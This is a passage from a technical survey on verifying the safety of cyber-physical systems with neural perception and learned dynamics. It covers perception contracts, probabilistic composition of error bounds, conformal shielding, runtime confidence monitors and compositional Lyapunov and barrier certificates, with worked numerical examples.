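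Sun and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the miss rate that accounts for fitting the network to the samples. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to samples. Their network has more than 8,000 parameters, so with 5,000 samples the bound is probably above 100%, and the measured miss rate is better evidence.

### Correcting an estimate

A car in traffic can't always wait for a better measurement. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the inverse contract to choose a more cautious estimate. Their method computes the set of states that could have produced the current estimate, discards those outside the invariant and selects the riskiest of the rest. The controller then acts as if that state were the true one. For example, if a camera estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, but the true distance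 could be anything from 14 to 25 metres, the controller brakes as if the car were 14 metres away.

By the accompanying theorem, the corrected system preserves the invariant under two assumptions. The first is that the perception module conforms fully to the contract. The second is that some risk function ranks the states so that any action safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

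This ranking is plausible for braking, where the danger lies in one direction. Steering generally has no such ranking, because cars at opposite edges of a lane need opposite actions. In the lane example, an estimate of 0 means the car may be up to 0.6 metres to either side. If the method picks 0.6 metres to the right when the car is 0.6 metres to the left, the controller moves it another 0.3 metres left. With 0.2 metres of wind, it ends up at 1.1 metres, outside the invariant. With the uncorrected estimate, it would have stayed within 0.8 metres.

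Miao and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. A Bayesian neural network supplied the inverse contract. Its weights are drawn at random on each run, so repeated runs on one estimate give a spread of possible true states. The network used 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of simulated driving.

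All 54 scenarios were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception networks. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe, while increasing the time taken by an average of 2.8%. In unfamiliar scenarios, the computed set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The paper attributes the 12 remaining failures to contract violations, which appear in its logs. But nine of the 12 involved one controller, which rescued only 6 of its 15 unsafe scenarios, whereas another was safe in all 15. All three controllers used the same perception networks and the same inverse contract, so the harm done by a violation seems to depend heavily on the controller.

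### Modelling the camera instead

Some researchers replace the camera with a mathematical model, such as one based on geometry, and verify the path from state to image to action. In a simple perspective camera with focal length F, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a horizontal position of F·X/Z, so the shape of a runway in the image follows from the aircraft's position. NNLander-VeriF, by Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), expresses this relation as a neural network and joins it to a neural controller so that existing verifiers can analyse both together. Hsieh, Li and colleagues say in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* that NNLander-VeriF had handled the largest images of any such study they knew of, at 16 × 16 black-and-white pixels, far smaller than LaneNet's 512 × 256.

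The geometric proof is strong, but it assumes that the image contains only the shapes in the model. According to Li and colleagues' 2023 paper, the approach also needs an expert to build a model for each application, and the landing study did not consider changes in the environment such as lighting.

The other option is to learn the camera model. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that resemble real ones, and used it to obtain a simpler network that maps states and environmental conditions directly to estimates. Akinwande and colleagues also verify a perception network on generated images in the braking study described in the first section. A verifier can cover every image the generator can produce, including rare ones that random sampling would miss. The proof assumes that the generator can produce every relevant image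 the real camera could.

Both kinds of camera model therefore leave a gap between the model and real images, much as contracts leave a gap between the samples and all possible images. To combine the approaches, a neural-network verifier could try to prove that a network conforms to M on every generated image, which would not require reasoning about time. Astorga and colleagues suggest a related combination, in which engineers search generated images for contract violations.

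### How often researchers state these assumptions

Perception contracts at least make the unproved premise explicit. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, found that this is unusual. They surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time monitoring of cyber-physical systems (physical systems under software control). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by type.

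Safety was the most common guarantee. Assumptions about sensing and perception together made up 8.5% of the assumption labels, compared with 53.8% for assumptions about models. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting performance or feasibility guarantees. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout.

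Some papers state no assumption about perception because their controller receives exact measurements, and others include perception implicitly in a broader model. But if a system depends on a camera and the assumption is unstated, engineers have nothing specific to test. A contract defines a set of allowed estimates for each state, so they can count how often the network's estimate falls outside that set.

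## Combining probabilistic guarantees

When a perception network sometimes violates its contract, engineers can still use its measured error rate to bound the probability that the vehicle leaves its safe states within a given number of steps. This is a weaker guarantee than those proved in the previous section. To get the bound, engineers have to combine error rates over time and across components, and how they should do this depends on whether errors tend to occur together.

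### From error counts to a Markov chain

The usual starting point is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network returned each estimate for each true state on a test dataset. If C(s, ŝ) is the count for true state s and estimate ŝ, dividing it by the total for s gives a probability:

α(s, ŝ) = C(s, ŝ) / (sum of C(s, y) over all estimates y).

The table of these probabilities is a probabilistic abstraction of perception, and it takes the place of the camera and the network in the loop. The controller π and the dynamics f stay as they are. The probability of moving from s to s′ in one step is therefore the total probability of the estimates that lead there:

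P(s, s′) = sum of α(s, ŝ) over all ŝ for which f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′.

This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker can compute the probability that the chain reaches an unsafe state. The size of the network doesn't matter, because building the table only requires running the network on labelled images.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to TaxiNet, the taxiway network described earlier, using five position bands and three headings. When the aircraft was centred and pointing ahead, the network's estimates from dark images were correct 499 times. Another 621 times, it estimated that the aircraft was centred but turned to one side, which would make the controller turn when it should go straight.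 With bright images, it was correct 964 times and made this error 44 times.

The chain draws a new estimate from the table at every step, regardless of what the network returned at the previous step. A real network that estimates wrongly from one image may well do so again on the next, because the two images look almost the same.

### Separate tables for light and dark

TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues built one table for each lighting condition, whereas an earlier study had combined all the images in one table. They define a scenario as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20, and join scenarios into sequences.

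The table below gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft leaves its safe range in two scenarios. Each column assumes that the aircraft starts in the stated position with at least 90% probability, so the figures allow for up to a 10% chance of the worst possible start.

| Sequence | Starts centred and aligned | Starts within 4.8 m of the line | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
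| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled, pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The pooled model chooses the lighting at random at every step, in the proportions found in the dataset. For an aircraft that starts aligned, it gives ten times the error probability of an all-bright run and little more than half that of an all-dark run. The pooled figure does not describe any real run, because lighting does not change at random from one image to the next as an aircraft taxis. Darkness is also more dangerous at the beginning of a run than later, probably because a bright stretch first gives the aircraft time to straighten up.

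To join scenarios without building one large model, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by a matrix A and a vector b. The matrix holds the probabilities of getting from each safe starting state to each safe final state, and the vector holds the probability of an error from each starting state. The summary of two scenarios in sequence is

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂),

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Computing the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds, after which any sequence was almost free. The model checker PRISM took 7 seconds to analyse two bright scenarios as a single model, but 482 seconds for 64 of them.

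The team also modelled a small race car that locates itself with a laser scanner. With a good start, its worst-case error probability over four segments of track was 0 on straights, 0.069 on right turns and 0.338 on left turns. They needed data only for each kind of segment, not for each possible track. They warn that their models are simplified and that readers shouldn't take the probabilities too literally.

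### Chaining error bounds over time

Engineers often don't know in advance how many scenarios a vehicle will encounter, or in which order, so Watson and colleagues give rules that use only an error bound for each scenario. Let φ and ψ be conditions on the probability distribution over the vehicle's possible states. The assertion {φ} C {ψ} {ε} holds for a scenario C if, for every starting distribution that satisfies φ, the probability of an error is at most ε and the distribution over states reached without an error satisfies ψ.

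Suppose that a second scenario C′ satisfies {φ′} C′ {ψ′} {ε′}, and that ψ implies φ′. The vehicle survives the first scenario with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If it survives, it starts the second in a way that meets φ′, so it survives that one with a conditional probability of at least 1 − ε′. The probability of an error in either scenario is therefore at most

1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).

The scenarios need not be independent, because the second factor in the formula is a conditional probability, even though the formula looks like the one for independent events. The condition ψ carries any information from the first scenario that is relevant to the second. This works only if the model's state includes everything that affects later errors.

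If a scenario preserves φ, engineers can apply the rule k times to get an error bound of 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The same bound holds for any mixture of scenarios if each one preserves φ and has an error probability of at most ε.

For example, suppose there are two safe states. From state 1, a scenario fails with probability 0.2, returns to state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1, ends in state 1 with probability 0.2 and returns to state 2 with probability 0.7. Let φ require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst start puts 0.7 on state 1, which gives an error probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The scenario also preserves φ. The bound for two runs is 1 − 0.83² = 0.311, close to the exact worst case of 0.301. (The numbers come from an example in the paper, which gives the one-run bound as 0.15, but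 that is too low for this start.)

For TaxiNet in bright light, the team found a condition that keeps the error probability at or below 0.01 per scenario, or at most 9.6% over ten scenarios. If the light can change between scenarios, the lowest reported bound is 0.306 per scenario, or 84% over five. For the race car on an arbitrary track, the lowest bound is 0.74 per segment, which is too high to be useful in practice. On tracks without left turns, the bound falls to 0.13 per segment, or 43% over four segments, although the exact calculation for four right turns from a good start gave only 6.9%.

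### Adding the failures of separate components

Components that work at the same time require a different calculation. Suppose that one component meets its contract in at least a share p₁ of all runs, and another in at least p₂. The two kinds of failure affect at most 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ of the runs. Even if they never coincide, both components meet their contracts in at least

1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

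of the runs. This is the union bound, and it makes no assumption about how the failures are related.

Vin and colleagues use it in ScenicProver, which combines simulation tests, machine-checked proofs and assumptions into one system-level figure. In their braking example, the car must stay more than 5 metres behind the one ahead. It estimates this distance by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The analysis gives a probability of at least 95.59% that the estimate is always accurate to within 0.1 metres, and assumes a 99% probability that the brakes respond as expected. The bound for the system is 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%.

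ScenicProver saves simulation time by dividing the scenes into two groups. In the first, every sensor with a manufacturer's guarantee is within its rated conditions, and a proof shows that the guarantees are enough. The tool counts these scenes as successes and spends all its simulation time on the rest. The second example, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, works the same way.

| | Braking system | Drone |
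|---|---|---|
| Scenes covered by sensor guarantees | 35% | 53% |
| Bound after 8 hours, without the guarantees | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Bound after 8 hours, with the guarantees | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence in the bound | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Vin and colleagues assumed the component guarantees without testing them. For the braking system, they assumed the accuracy of the radar and the laser sensor, an exact speedometer and the 99% figure for the brakes. For the drone, they assumed the accuracy of the satellite and visual position sensors in their rated conditions, and a limit on how far the drone's movement deviates from its commands. The braking study also simulated its "learned" camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, instead of using a real perception network.

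The drone's improvement comes entirely from scenes that the tool didn't simulate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists a formula by which n trials without a failure show, with confidence c, that the failure rate is at most 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). The ordinary test had 1,752 flights and no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.39%. The compositional analysis had 1,738 flights and no failures, but it also counted 1,980 unsimulated scenes as successes, which lowers the bound to 0.19%.

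In the braking logs, the distance estimate broke its contract in 220 of 3,594 valid simulations (6.1%) across all scenes, and in 197 of 3,643 (5.4%) outside the rated conditions. If the estimate never failed inside those conditions, the rate across all scenes should have been about 3.6%. The gap between 3.6% and 6.1% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated sensors therefore don't seem to meet the guarantees that the proof assumes, unless the two sets of simulations differed in some other way.

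Each bound also has a confidence level, which is the probability that the testing procedure produces a true bound. Vin and colleagues multiply these levels, so two bounds with 99.9% confidence each have a combined confidence of about 99.8%. This assumes that the evidence for each bound is independent, not that the components fail independently. Two detectors may fail in the same fog, but the evidence about each is still independent if engineers test them on separate random samples. If engineers measure both on the same mislabelled images, both measurements may be wrong together, even if the detectors fail independently.

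*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) avoids assuming that the evidence is independent by applying the union bound to the confidence levels as well. If two bounds each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.2%, so the confidence is again 99.8%. The paper also counts two sources that share labels as one source.

*Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska et al., 2010) gives a probabilistic version of the simple assume-guarantee rule. If M₁ satisfies A with probability at least p, and M₂ satisfies G with probability at least q whenever A holds with probability at least p, then M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies G with probability at least q. Suppose a controller has at least a 0.8 probability of warning a device before shutting it down, and the device fails in 10% of shutdowns without a warning and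 in no others. The pair then works with probability at least 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. A model checker can verify both premises automatically. Components in these models make their random choices independently, so the model must explicitly include any shared cause, such as glare.

### Failures with a shared cause

If a system needs both of its components to work, and each fails 1% of the time, the probability that at least one fails is 1.99% if the failures are independent and at most 2% otherwise. Assuming independence makes almost no difference here, but it makes a large difference for redundant components, where the system fails only if both components fail.

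Suppose that two detectors each miss 1% of frames. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same frame 0.01% of the time. If glare causes every miss in both, they do so 1% of the time, which is 100 times as often. In general, if the failure probabilities are p and q, the probability that both fail lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

These are the Fréchet bounds, which *R-BED* uses unless there is evidence of independence. For the two detectors, the bounds are 0 and 1%, so the second detector does not strengthen the guarantee.

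Testing could establish the lower figure, but it would take far more data. The formula for trials without failures requires about 300 independent frames without a miss to show with 95% confidence that one detector misses at most 1%, and about 30,000 to show that the pair misses at most 0.01%. The frames would have to come from many different drives, because consecutive video frames are too similar to count as independent trials.

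*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often redundant language-model agents fail together, in an experiment with 18,000 missions. When two agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. Giving one of them a different model significantly reduced the dependence between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company brought no significant further reduction. A second camera that runs the same network may therefore add little protection, although the size of the effect could be quite different for perception networks.

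The same problem arises over time. Suppose a crash requires three consecutive wrong estimates, and each estimate is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that a given three consecutive estimates are all wrong is 0.05³ = 0.0125%. But if the network fails throughout every foggy stretch, and fog covers 5% of the road, the probability is about 5%, or 400 times as high. The overall confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so a Markov chain built from it gives 0.0125% for both.

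Errors that occur together can be less dangerous than independent ones. Suppose each frame has a 5% chance of a wrong estimate, and one wrong estimate is enough to cause a crash. If the errors are independent, the probability of a crash within 100 frames is 99.4%. If they occur only in fog that lasts for all 100 frames, it is 5%. Engineers therefore need to know which combinations of errors are dangerous before they can tell whether an independence assumption is conservative.

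One remedy is to make the cause part of the model, as Watson and colleagues do with lighting. Suppose that glare affects 2% of frames, and that each of two detectors misses 45% of those and 0.1% of the others. Each then misses about 1% of frames overall. Even if their misses are independent once the lighting is known, the probability that both miss is

0.02 × 0.45² + 0.98 × 0.001² ≈ 0.4%,

which is 40 times the figure from the overall rates. This only works for causes that engineers have identified and labelled in their data. Within each condition, the model still treats errors as independent.

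### Allowing a range of error rates

A confusion matrix is estimated from a finite dataset, and the vehicle may later operate in a different environment. Peper and colleagues address both problems. They give each estimated probability a confidence interval based on the number of observations behind it. The model checker then finds the probabilities within those intervals that make failure most likely. This gives a nested guarantee, such as "with 95% confidence in the data, the system succeeds with a probability of at least 69%". A later section covers how errors in learned transition probabilities add up.

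Before using the system in a new environment, engineers collect fresh data there. For each true state, they first treat all possible error probabilities as equally likely, then update with the new counts and compute the chance that the true probabilities lie within the old intervals. This chance is the model's validity in that state.

The main test was a synthetic task in which an agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. Random noise in the waypoint's estimated position simulated perception errors. From the starting corner, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69. In four environments like the original, the validity was between 0.65 and 0.78, and the agent always succeeded. In ten environments with a strong bias in the estimates, the validity was 0.0000, and the success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%.

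The separation is clear, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller biases because they couldn't conclusively classify them as familiar or new. Their overall validity score is the median over all states, which keeps states with little data from dominating it. Up to half the states, possibly including a dangerous one, can therefore have a lower validity than the score.

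The 95% confidence seems to apply to each state separately rather than to the whole model, which has 576 states, because the algorithm as printed widens the intervals to account for the number of possible estimates but not for the number of true states. The safety figure also depends heavily on how finely engineers divide the space. In a separate comparison, reducing the cell width from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.695 for the same system.

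Intervals protect against some dependence between errors, because the model checker can use a different probability from the interval at each step. If an error is never more than 7% likely, whatever happened before, then the probability of three errors in a row is at most 0.07³, or about 0.03%. But in the fog example, the probability of another error after the first is close to 100%, which an interval around the average rate of 5% doesn't include.

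### Sets of possible states

With conformal prediction, the network instead returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Engineers run the network on labelled calibration images and record the probability it gave the true state in each. They then choose a cutoff that about 95% of these probabilities pass. For a new image, they keep every state whose probability passes the cutoff. This works for any network, but an inaccurate one returns large sets.

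Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) used these sets to restrict the actions of a simulated taxiing robot in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They first computed, for each true state and action, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next five steps. A program called a shield permits an action only if this probability is at most λ for every state in the predicted set. If no action qualifies, the robot has to stop or ask for help.

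The 95% guarantee applies to a new image from the same distribution as the calibration images. It doesn't yet hold in the closed loop, because the shield changes which states the robot visits and therefore which images it receives. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield running and repeating the process, but leave this for future work.

Even if the guarantee held at every step, it would be weaker for a whole journey. With 99% coverage per image, the union bound guarantees only a probability of at least 70% that all 30 sets on a 30-step journey contain the true state.

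The team did prove a bound for the whole journey, assuming perfect perception. If the robot starts safely and never gets stuck, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, the same formula as for repeated scenarios. With the strictest setting tested, λ = 0.1, the bound is 96% over 30 steps, so the theorem guarantees little for journeys of that length.

The results for imperfect perception were measured with a probabilistic model. Higher coverage led to fewer failures but made the robot get stuck more often. At 95% coverage, the robot was sometimes more likely to complete its journey than with a shield that trusted a single estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, it usually completed fewer journeys because it got stuck so often. These results come from a table of how often the network returned each set in each true state, so they too treat errors at successive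 steps as independent.

### Monitoring confidence during operation

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin et al., 2022) estimates whether a safety proof applies at a particular moment. The paper expresses the proof's conditions as a logical formula over separate assumptions, for example that the perception error is small and that the vehicle model is accurate. A monitor for each assumption outputs the probability that it currently holds, and a function combines these probabilities into a confidence in the safety guarantee. In two case studies, the combined monitor was better calibrated than the separate ones and predicted safety violations.

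The combining function must again account for dependence between assumptions. If two necessary assumptions each hold with a probability of 95%, both hold with a probability of 90.25% if they are independent, and the union bound guarantees at least 90% even if they are not. If either assumption is enough for safety, the probability that at least one holds is 99.75% with independence, but only 95% is guaranteed without it. The monitors also have to be well calibrated in the conditions where the vehicle operates, which is hard to ensure in an unfamiliar environment.

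### Measuring components together

Bounds that assume nothing about dependence become weak as the number of components grows. If m components succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all of them succeed is at least

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)).

If four components each succeed 75% of the time, the lower bound on the probability that all four succeed is 0, whereas multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, gives 32%. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve the bound by measuring how often groups of components succeed on the same task.

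To illustrate their method, suppose that three components each succeed in 60% of tasks and that each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. The tasks in which components 1 and 2 both succeed, and those in which components 1 and 3 both succeed, all lie within the 60% in which component 1 succeeds. These two groups must therefore overlap in at least 46.5% + 46.5% − 60% = 33% of all tasks, and all three components succeed in that overlap. Without the data on pairs, the guaranteed minimum would be 0.

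For larger systems, a linear program finds the lowest probability of complete success consistent with all the measurements and their confidence intervals. In a four-stage pipeline, data on single components and pairs gave a lower bound of 0.2455. Adding data on groups of three raised the bound to 0.4116.

Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead can give the wrong probability, even when the model matches the data. In the three-component example, one common model gives a 39% probability that all three succeed, but the same data are also consistent with 33%. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases and only narrows the confidence interval around 39%. If the true figure is 33%, a larger sample therefore makes the fitted model more misleading.

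Joint measurements give up some of the advantages of verifying components separately, because engineers have to run several components on the same inputs. If they can run all of them together, they can measure the success of the whole system directly and do not need a rule for combining guarantees. A certificate based on joint measurements also applies only to the model versions and mix of tasks in the data. If engineers retrain one component, its failures may begin to coincide with those of another even if its own error rate stays the same, so they have to measure the group again.

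## Contracts between coupled dynamics models

Trucks in a convoy, drones in formation and generators on a power grid continuously affect one another's motion. Engineers can learn a separate dynamics model for each of them, each with far fewer inputs than a single model of the whole group. Each component's contract has the form "if the neighbours stay within their bounds, this component stays within its own". Because these contracts rely on one another, the proof uses the circular rule with its induction over time. The numerical bounds must also be compatible, which depends on how the components affect each other.

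### A coupled pair

Let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of two components from their targets. Suppose engineers have proved that, after one step, each component i satisfies

|xᵢ′| ≤ 0.5|xᵢ| + 0.3|xⱼ| + w,

where j is the other component and w is a bound on the error of the learned model. If both deviations are at most 1, the next ones are at most 0.8 + w, which is no more than 1 if w ≤ 0.2. The box |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1 is then an invariant.

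The same inequality limits how close we can prove the pair gets to its target. If both deviations are at most r, they are at most 0.8r + w one step later, so the bound shrinks toward 5w but no further. Without coupling, it would shrink toward 2w, so coupling amplifies the effect of model error. With a coupling of c instead of 0.3, the box is invariant only if w ≤ 0.5 − c, which at c = 0.5 requires a model with no error.

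At c = 0.6 the pair can diverge. For example, the system x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂ and x₂′ = 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ satisfies the inequality. Each component alone would halve its deviation every step, but the coupled system's matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.1, so if both deviations start at 1, they grow by 10% per step.

The small-gain condition distinguishes these cases. With a coupling of 0.3, if |x₂| never exceeds b and the model is exact, |x₁| settles to at most 0.3b/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6b. The factor 0.6 is the gain from x₂ to x₁. A disturbance is multiplied by both gains as it travels round the loop, so it shrinks if their product is less than 1. The product is 0.36 with a coupling of 0.3, and 1.44 with a coupling of 0.6. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) explains that the condition gets its name because it holds whenever the gains are small enough.

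A pair can satisfy the condition even if the square box is not invariant. If x₂ affects x₁ with strength 0.6 and x₁ affects x₂ with strength 0.3, the product of the gains is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. From x₁ = x₂ = 1, x₁ can rise to 1.1, which is outside the square box. The box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 0.7 is invariant, even with a model error of up to 0.05. Engineers therefore have to choose a suitable bound for each component.

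### Certificates for one component

Real components have several variables and nonlinear equations, so engineers need a more general measure of deviation than |x|. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere, and this number decreases along every trajectory. Engineers can check this decrease from the equations of motion without solving them.

A component with neighbours also receives inputs, which can increase V. Input-to-state stability means the deviation never exceeds the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting deviation and fades with time, and the other depends only on the largest input. In the pair above, with an exact model, |x₁| after t steps is at most 0.5ᵗ|x₁(0)| + 0.6 max|x₂|.

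A barrier certificate proves safety rather than convergence. It is a function whose value is below a threshold on all starting states and above it on all unsafe ones. No trajectory can cross the threshold from below, so the states below it form an invariant. According to *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), a barrier certificate exists if and only if the system is safe, but it may still be hard to find.

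### How local certificates combine

*Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) uses a contract for continuous-time systems that needs no induction over steps. Each component i has a Lyapunov function Vᵢ and, for each neighbour j, a function χᵢⱼ with χᵢⱼ(a) < a for every positive a. The contract is that whenever Vᵢ is at least χᵢⱼ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour, Vᵢ falls at a rate of at least αᵢVᵢ, where αᵢ is a positive constant. Since χᵢⱼ(a) < a, the component with the largest V always meets this condition, so the largest V keeps falling and the whole system approaches its target.

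Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use a version for discrete steps:

Vᵢ′ ≤ (sum of γᵢⱼVⱼ over i and its neighbours) + ψ|dᵢ|.

Here dᵢ is an outside disturbance, and the coefficients γᵢⱼ for each component must sum to at most 1 − ε. If V is the largest of the Vᵢ and d the largest disturbance, then V′ ≤ (1 − ε)V + ψ|d|. After k steps, V is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ times its starting value, plus ψ|d|/ε. This bound does not depend on the number of components, so a disturbance cannot build up as it passes down a long line of vehicles, a property engineers call string stability.

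Other proofs check whether all eigenvalues of the whole coefficient matrix are smaller than 1 in magnitude. If they are, some weighted sum of the Vᵢ falls at every step when there are no disturbances. For the same Lyapunov functions, this test accepts more systems than the row-sum test, but its result can change as the system grows. In a chain of components like those in the pair, each coupled to its immediate neighbours with strength 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is 0.8 for two components, 0.92 for three, 0.985 for four and 1.02 for five, so adding a fifth component to a stable chain of four can make it diverge.

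Barriers combine more simply. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each component a function hᵢ that is negative in unsafe states and require

rate of change of hᵢ ≥ sum of μᵢⱼhⱼ over i and its neighbours,

where μᵢⱼ is not negative for any neighbour j. If hᵢ falls to 0 while every neighbour's h is at least 0, the right-hand side is at least 0, so hᵢ cannot fall further. No condition on eigenvalues is necessary. Strong coupling instead makes it harder to find a controller that satisfies the inequality for each component.

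### Coupling that conserves energy

Small-gain conditions depend only on the strength of a coupling, not its direction. Suppose x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂ as in the diverging pair, but x₂′ = −0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂. The gains are still 1.2, so the condition fails. But x₁² + x₂² falls by 39% at every step, because the x₁x₂ terms cancel.

Dissipativity conditions require each component to have a stored quantity, like energy, that rises no faster than its surroundings supply it. If an equal loss in another component cancels every gain through the coupling, the total stored quantity cannot rise without an outside supply. In continuous time, this holds however strong the coupling is.

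Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, build this property into learned dynamics models. Each model has the form

rate of change of x = [J(x) − R(x)]∇H(x) + G(x)u,

where H is the component's energy, u is a control input, and ∇H shows how the energy changes with each variable. The matrix J moves energy around inside the component, R removes it, and G describes the effect of the input. Neural networks can represent H, R and G, while the researchers assume that J is known. The construction prevents J from creating energy and R from adding any, whatever the networks' weights are.

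To join several models, the researchers add their energies and insert a coupling matrix C that only transfers energy between components. The joined model has the same property as its parts, so no verifier has to check it. However, the property is guaranteed only for the model's equations, not for the physical system. It also bounds the state only if the energy H grows with distance from the target, which an unconstrained network does not ensure.

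The researchers trained models of two spring-and-damper systems separately, on 100 trajectories each. When joined by a known coupling, the models accurately predicted the motion of the connected system without any data from it. When the coupling was unknown, four observed transitions were enough to learn it. The researchers also predicted the motion of a chain of ten such systems without further training. They included no baseline, arguing that a single model could not learn the connected system without data from it. The experiments tested prediction and did not prove safety.

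Neary and Topcu also bound the joined model's error. Let εᵢ be the error in component i's own dynamics, ηⱼ the error in the energy gradient of component j, σᵢⱼ the strength of the learned coupling and γᵢⱼ the error in it. The error in the rate of change is then at most

sum over i of [εᵢ + sum over j ≠ i of (γᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼηⱼ)].

The published formula counts each pair twice using only the later component's ηⱼ, so its bound can be too small if the earlier component's model is less accurate. In a chain of ten components with a known coupling of strength 1 and all other errors equal to 0.01, the bound is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28. It applies at a single moment, and errors in the predicted position can still build up over time.

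### An algebra of Lyapunov contracts

In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) use category theory to treat safety contracts and Lyapunov functions in closely related ways. A certificate for a machine consists of a set of safe states, an assumption about inputs and a guarantee about outputs. From a safe state, any input that satisfies the assumption must lead to a safe state, and the output in every safe state must satisfy the guarantee.

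The wiring between machines has its own certificate, which shows that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions, much as in Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem. Certified machines joined by certified wiring provably form a certified system, even if the wiring contains loops. Each machine's output depends on its current state but not on its current input, which provides the delay that circular reasoning needs.

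Another rule covers abstraction. If a simplified model simulates a detailed one, a certificate for the simplified model also gives one for the detailed model. Engineers can therefore replace a component with a coarser version before combining it with others, provided they can prove that the coarser version simulates the original.

For differential equations, numerical inequalities replace the true-or-false conditions, and the wiring's certificate includes an amount of "slack". Suppose that each of two components satisfies

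rate of change of Vᵢ ≤ −Vᵢ + cVⱼ.

Adding the two inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least 1 − c times its value, because the wiring reduces the components' natural decay rate by c. With c = 0.6, a decay rate of 0.4 remains and the pair is stable. With c = 1.2, the bound no longer guarantees decay, so the proof fails. The slacks add up when one wiring diagram is nested inside another.

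The theorem therefore still requires the small-gain check, which the paper describes as non-trivial, but it gives a general way to carry that check through a large design. Capucci and Myers do not provide a method for finding Lyapunov functions and leave practical implementation to future work.

### Learned certificates

Several teams have trained neural networks as local Lyapunov or barrier functions. The table shows what their proofs cover and includes the port-Hamiltonian models for comparison.

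| Study | Dynamics | Components in training or direct certification | Largest system after reuse | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neary and Topcu | learned | 2 | 10 | prediction tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | known | 4 to 8 | 100 | samples and simulation |
| Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) | known | 10 | none | formal proof |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | learned | up to 10 | 50 | neural-network verifier |
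| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | learned | up to 6 | 300 | neural-network verifier |

Zhang and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together for trucks, drones and two kinds of power system. Their method earned the highest reward in three of four small tasks, but a reinforcement learning method with its own Lyapunov function did better in the fourth, a set of five microgrids. They then ran the controllers on 100 trucks and 100 drones without retraining. Tracking errors were lower than those of a classical linear controller and up to 75% lower than those of a multi-agent reinforcement learning method.

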